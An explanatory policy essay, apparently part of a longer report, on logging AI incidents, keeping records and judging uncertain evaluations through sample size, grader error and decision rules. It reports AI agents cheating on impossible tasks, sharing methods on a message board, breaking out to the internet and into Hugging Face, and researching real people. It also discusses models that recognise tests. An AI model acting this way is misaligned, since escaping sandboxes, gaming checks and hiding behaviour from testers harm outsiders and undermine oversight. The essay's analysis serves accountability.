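SolarWinds' staff rated the severity of two related attacks separately, and rated both too low. To avoid this, a repeated event should automatically move up a level, and lowering a level should require a written reason and a second person's approval.

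On this scale, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May was level 3, and staff would have paused the run on June 27. These levels benefit from hindsight, and pausing tests this readily would sometimes interrupt harmless ones. OpenAI is now adopting a similar approach for its most severe alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

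### Times, causes and closing an entry

Each log entry needs to record separately when the event began and ended, when the first warning appeared, when someone recognised what it was, and when the company told each outside party. A single "incident date" would not show most of what went wrong at OpenAI.

Anthropic's fourth intrusion shows how far apart these times can be. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's search in July missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, so the company announced only three incidents, in good faith. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering records that METR had requested, and Anthropic published the fourth case on September 9.

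First accounts of an incident are often incomplete. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's notice of July 16 mentioned access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and the company followed with a technical reconstruction on July 27. The log therefore needs an audit trail that shows an investigator what the company believed on a given day. The audit trail may be the most valuable part of the log in a lawsuit about what a company knew.

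*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 framework, sorts causes into the system itself (such as its training), the context (such as a planted instruction) and errors in the agent's reasoning. A log entry should allow for several causes, since both July events had more than one. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the right instructions.

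ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model at OpenAI had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Faced with tasks that many of them believed were impossible, the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training, where agents had earned rewards for similar shortcuts. It could trace this because it still had the training transcripts, which a rule limited to evaluation records wouldn't cover.

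The framework asks developers to retain information about an agent's tools, among other records. This information was essential at OpenAI because the message board was stored on the package server rather than in any transcript.

The entry should name someone responsible for each fix and describe how staff tested it. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt its package server and blocked the routes the agents had used. The server's records show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses that day. OpenAI had fixed a software flaw and promptly told the supplier about it, but the agents were still trying to get out, and within two days of the rebuild they had found another way to the internet.

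The evidence for closing a serious log entry should include a rerun of the task that caused the incident, in a more tightly isolated environment. Anthropic's replay method would work well for this, because a developer could start the corrected model from the point where the old one went wrong.

Claims about better monitoring need the same kind of test. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An outsider with the old transcripts could check these claims by running the monitors on them. But if engineers improved a monitor by studying those transcripts, catching the old incident would be weak evidence that it would catch the next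 one. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

### Users' privacy

The obvious objection to keeping so much data is that it threatens privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a company that stores those conversations for years may leak them or have to hand them over in court. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. European data protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

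This objection is weak for most evaluations, since a simulated hacking task involves no customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face copied private data and working passwords, and Mythos 5 researched real people. Transcripts of an intrusion may contain strangers' data, so a developer should restrict access to the transcripts, remove what investigators don't need, and make sure the owners have replaced any stolen passwords.

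The objection is strong for customers' conversations. A developer could delete most of them after 30 days but keep a short technical record of each agent session, with the time, the model version, the tools it used and whether the safeguards were on. If a monitor or a user reports a problem within the 30 days, staff would preserve the full conversation, limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

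A 30-day limit would have preserved the evidence of the Hugging Face break-in itself and of AISI's incident, but not of the agents' first note in May or Anthropic's intrusion in January. That loss is probably acceptable for ordinary conversations, because keeping everyone's chats for years would expose millions of people to catch a few incidents that are discovered late. Keeping logs of evaluations, training runs and a developer's own internal agents intrudes much less on privacy, and all the evidence that a 30-day limit would have destroyed in these cases came from those sources.

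## What counts as reasonable design when measurements are uncertain

A developer that keeps every transcript may still be wrong about its model, because tests cover only a sample of tasks, graders make mistakes, and some models can detect that they are being tested. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the result was right, whether the method was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and whether the developer recorded how uncertain the result was.

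The quality of an evaluation's design does not determine whether its conclusion is correct. Suppose a model can complete 22% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and its developer has promised extra safeguards at 20%. Even if the developer picks 100 tasks at random, writes good prompts and grades the answers carefully, the model will score below 20% about one time in four by chance. Another developer might put ten badly worded questions to a harmless model and correctly conclude that it is harmless.

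### Judging the method rather than the result

There is a good case for judging records under a records duty only by the method used and the uncertainty stated. An authority rarely knows the true figure, and as the judge in the SolarWinds case recognised, even a sound system can produce mistakes. If 200 careful tests each have a 2.5% chance of missing a problem, about five will miss one. Punishing the developers who ran those five tests would encourage others to test less or record less. Accounting law similarly requires reasonable assurance rather than perfection, and the state AI laws excuse some statements that were reasonable when the developer made them.

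One objection is that this excuses weak tests. A developer could ask its model ten questions about pathogens, get no useful answers, record this honestly, and release the model, even though the record would be nearly worthless as evidence that the model is safe.

A developer that asks a model only ten questions would not meet a duty to use a reasonable method if competent testers routinely ask hundreds. The standard also rises as testers learn more. A prompt that was good practice in 2025 may be a poor choice in 2027 if researchers have since shown that it makes capable models look weak.

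A regulator could compare a developer's testing method with published research and government testers' methods, as well as with its competitors' methods. If competitors were the only standard, bad tests would count as reasonable whenever all developers tested badly. An American appeals court dealt with this problem in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

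Comparison works less well for a new kind of test, because there is little to compare it with. A wrong result should not by itself count as a breach of the record-keeping duty, but it should lead the developer to re-examine the method. Other laws can decide who pays for any harm.

### Too few tests, or tests that are too alike

Suppose a developer gives an agent 300 chances to sabotage its work, and the agent never does. If its true rate of sabotage were 1%, it would get through 300 independent chances without sabotage only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of chances gives roughly this 95% upper limit.

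This assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Perhaps the developer wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times. An agent that behaves well once in a scenario will probably do so again, so the later runs add less information. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth only about 55 independent ones:

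300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 55

The upper limit on the sabotage rate is then about 3/55, or 5.5%. If customers gave the agent 10,000 similar chances a day, the limit would be about 550 acts of sabotage a day, rather than 100. To lower it much, the developer needs more scenarios, because running each one 100 times instead of ten would raise the effective number only from 55 to about 59.

Published scores often rest on few scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test in which the security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat to pass a check. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. If all scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so one unusual scenario could account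 for nearly the whole gap between the two models.

METR takes related tasks into account when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its test had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random sets of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and recalculates the result each time. The resulting range often runs from half the estimate to double it.

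A handful of tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' results changed by only 5 to 10%. High scores on five public research tasks explained most of the drop, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

### Weak elicitation, grader error and inconsistent answers

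Adding more tasks doesn't help if the prompt is poor. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests, and found that the questions that worked best on one model could do little better than guessing on another. *AlienBench* (2026) found a similar problem in creative writing. It asked models to invent alien creatures and had three AI graders score how strange they were. The graders mostly agreed, but scores changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, so agreement between graders is not evidence that the prompt was good.

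Graders add errors of their own. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behaviour, an AI grader agreed with the majority of three human graders on about 90% of the items checked, which was about as often as the humans agreed with each other. That sounds reassuring, but a 10% error rate can badly distort a low score. If a model really succeeds at 15% of tasks and the grader gets one in ten wrong in either direction, the expected score is 22%:

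0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22

With a limit of 20%, this error would trigger unnecessary safeguards. The opposite error is more dangerous. A grader that misses 30% of real successes but makes no other mistakes would report a true rate of 24% as about 17%, which is below the limit.

A developer that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. In the first example, it would subtract 10 percentage points from the measured rate, because the grader marks 10% of failures as successes, and then divide by 0.8, which gives 15% again. The developer can estimate the error rates by having people check a sample, but people make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

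The correction also assumes that the grader is as easy to fool as it was in the sample. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, a developer can't safely reuse error rates measured on an older model.

Models and graders can also give different results when run again. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) used ten measures to score AI agents doing research. On eight of them, rerunning the agent changed the score more than regrading the same record did, while regrading changed it more on the other two.

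In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) found that high scores can hide this inconsistency. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy and arranged them in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

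For a safeguard, consistency across repeated attempts matters more than the average success rate. If a safeguard blocks 97% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. A record should therefore include the results of repeated attempts as well as the average.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

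*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found signs of this inside models. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones well above chance in all six.

But a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one. Li and colleagues asked their models directly whether they were being tested, and a model working on a task may never consider that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also describes an experiment where researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it would with real users. This evidence shows that models could behave differently in tests, but not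 how often they do.

This uncertainty is hard to quantify. If a model behaves well in 300 tests because it recognises them, another 3,000 will probably give the same reassuring result. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, which may be the most honest response in such a case. A developer that does issue one should follow Li and colleagues' advice and report both the score and how recognisable the test was.

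Even measurements of how well models recognise tests depend on the evaluator's choices. Using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to eight percentage points for some models, and results also depended on which company's models had produced the real conversations. Developers need to record these choices too.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would score noticeably higher than one without it. Such tests are becoming harder to design. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and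 optimisation tasks, so comparing a model with those people no longer shows how far its abilities extend.

Writing harder tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, before counting the cost of creating the tasks.

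Many important tasks have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is useful evidence about the models' judgment, but such a test takes expert time, and its results depend on which experts the evaluator asks.

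Different measures of the same ability can also give very different results. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far below METR's 27 hours at a similar success rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks that software can mark, while real work is messier. This is plausible, although METR and OpenAI used different tasks, models and ways of judging success.

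*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that the rate of improvement is much more certain than any single model's level. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, and those estimates are uncertain. Changing how the analysis treated them shifted the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model estimated at six hours could then have a true time horizon anywhere from about 2.6 to 14 hours, so the estimate is a poor basis for a rule that applies at exactly eight hours.

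METR's correction of its own results is a good example of how to handle an error. In March 2026 it fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent models' results, which fell by up to 20%. It published the old formula, the new one and the effect on each model. Developers should do the same when they change the tasks in a test, because new tasks can change what the test measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its task update did this slightly.

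### Finding rare incidents

A developer searching its transcripts for incidents has a different problem, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless. Suppose a million transcripts contain ten serious incidents, and a monitoring program detects 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless transcripts | about 1,000 | about 999,000 |

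Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, staff need about 168 hours to find nine incidents. They may start closing alerts without reading them properly, so they can miss incidents even if the program is accurate. Anthropic's search for intrusions faced a much harder version of this problem because its first scan flagged almost 2% of the transcripts.

A second check can make the work manageable. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and filters out 98% of the false ones, staff have to read about 29 alerts, of which eight or nine are real. But the second check may discard a real incident, so the developer should measure its error rate too.

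The number of incidents the program misses is much harder to estimate. In the example, reading 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts that it didn't flag would have about a 0.1% chance of turning up the missed one. A developer can instead plant transcripts of known or simulated incidents and count how many the program catches. If it catches all 20 planted incidents, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of incidents like those. That estimate may not hold for new kinds of incident, which may look quite different.

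A monitoring system can be reasonable even if it misses one incident in ten, but a developer that never tried to measure how many incidents it missed is much harder to defend.

### How testing laboratories decide near a limit

Laboratories that test steel, food or measuring instruments also have to decide whether an uncertain result meets a limit. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, explains that the general requirements for their competence are in an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The standard requires a laboratory that declares that something passed or failed to have a decision rule, which is a rule for how it takes uncertainty into account.

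ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes the main choices. Under "simple acceptance", the laboratory compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty, so a result exactly on the limit has up to a 50% chance of being a false pass. The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the value the laboratory will accept. If the margin equals the usual 95% uncertainty, the chance of a false pass is below 2.5%.

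These rules can give opposite answers for an AI evaluation. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards at a 20% success rate, and its model completes 15 of 100 independent tasks. The model passes under simple acceptance because its score is below the limit. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 23%, so the true rate could well be above the limit. With 100 tasks, the guard band is about eight percentage points, so the model would need to score 12% or less to pass.

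ILAC also allows for results in between, which would suit AI evaluations well. The developer in the example could adopt this rule:

| Tasks completed out of 100 | ILAC's term | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Pass | No extra safeguards |
| 13 to 19 | Conditional pass | Add safeguards until a larger test gives a clear pass |
| 20 to 27 | Conditional fail | Add safeguards, and look for the cause before testing again |
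| 28 or more | Fail | Add safeguards and tell the board |

A guard band makes false passes rarer but false failures more common, so some developers would add safeguards they didn't need. They could avoid much of this by testing on more tasks. If the model completed 60 of 400 tasks, also 15%, the interval would narrow to roughly 12% to 19%, entirely below the limit.

When outsiders would bear the harm, the margin around the limit should also give them the benefit of the doubt. Speeding tickets work the other way, because police need to be very sure that a driver was speeding before they issue one. Using that approach for dangerous abilities would reward developers for running small tests. If the limit were 20%, a model that completed seven of 20 tasks would score 35%, but its 95% interval would start at about 18%, so the developer could argue that nobody had proved the true rate was above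 the limit.

ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the pass/fail rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. An AI developer that tests its own model is effectively both laboratory and customer, so no one else holds it to the rule. The developer could partly solve this by publishing the rule in its safety framework or having its board approve it.

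But the standard doesn't require laboratories to be cautious. *Decision Rule* (2022), from the commercial testing company TÜV, adopts simple acceptance unless the customer or the relevant standard requires something else, and doesn't declare the uncertainty in the test report. A law that only required AI developers to have a decision rule would let them do the same.

Guard bands work only for errors whose size a laboratory can estimate. A margin of eight points covers the random error from choosing 100 tasks, but not the error caused by a bad prompt or a model that recognises the test.

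### A test of reasonable design

Together, these problems suggest five conditions that an authority could use to judge a developer's method without knowing whether the result was right:

1. **Staff fixed the decision rule before the test.** The rule says which result leads to which action and how uncertainty counts.
2. **The record states the error.** It gives a range for the score, allows for related tasks, and reports how often the grader was wrong.
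3. **Staff logged every deviation from the plan.** This includes changes that seemed harmless.
4. **The record lists the known blind spots.** These are errors that the range doesn't cover, such as weak elicitation or a model that may have recognised the test.
5. **Someone reviews the method on a schedule.** The review compares it with new research and with any results that turned out to be wrong.

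A weakness should count as "known" if published research or the developer's own staff had identified it. If only the weaknesses that managers had personally noticed counted, a developer could shorten its list of known weaknesses by not looking for them.

The reviews need to be frequent. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, so a test that was hard in January could be far too easy by December. Reviewing with each major model, and at least every few months, would be safer than reviewing once a year.

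Two hypothetical developers have both promised extra safeguards if a model completes 20% of hacking tasks. Each tests a model on 100 of these tasks, and each model completes 15.

| Condition | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Approved two weeks before the test, with the four outcomes above | "Below 20%", with nothing about uncertainty |
| Error | 9% to 23%; staff checked 50 grades by hand and found one mistake | None stated |
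| Deviations | A tool broke in four runs; staff logged this before grading and reran them | Staff changed the grading model halfway through and left no note |
| Blind spots | The model recognised many of the tasks as tests; staff tried only two sets of prompts | "None known" |
| Review | With each new model, and every three months | None since 2025 |
| Action | Adds safeguards and plans a larger test | Releases the model without extra safeguards |

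Developer A passes and Developer B fails. Suppose A tries a better prompt at its next review, and the same model completes 26 of 100 tasks. The first score understated what the model could do, but A's design was still reasonable because A had listed weak prompts as a blind spot and its safeguards were already on.

Suppose outside researchers test B's model thoroughly and find that it can complete only 10% of such tasks. B was right to release it without extra safeguards, but only by luck. Its records still fail, just as Industrial Bio-Test's invented data would have been unacceptable even if every product it tested had been safe.

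A developer could try to satisfy these conditions on paper with a very weak test, but stating the error makes this harder. A model that fails all ten questions on a test could still have a true success rate of about 26%, so a developer with a 20% limit and a rule that counts uncertainty couldn't pass the model on that evidence. The conditions give less protection against a large but badly designed test, because its error range would be narrow despite the flaws. An expert would have to look for those flaws by reading the transcripts and judging the list of blind spots.

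Evaluation and logging requirements can't stop a developer from choosing a lax limit. A developer that promises safeguards only when a model completes 90% of hacking tasks can design the test well, keep excellent records and still release a dangerous model. A duty to keep records would let outsiders see that choice, but deciding whether 90% is acceptable requires a separate rule about how much risk a developer may take.
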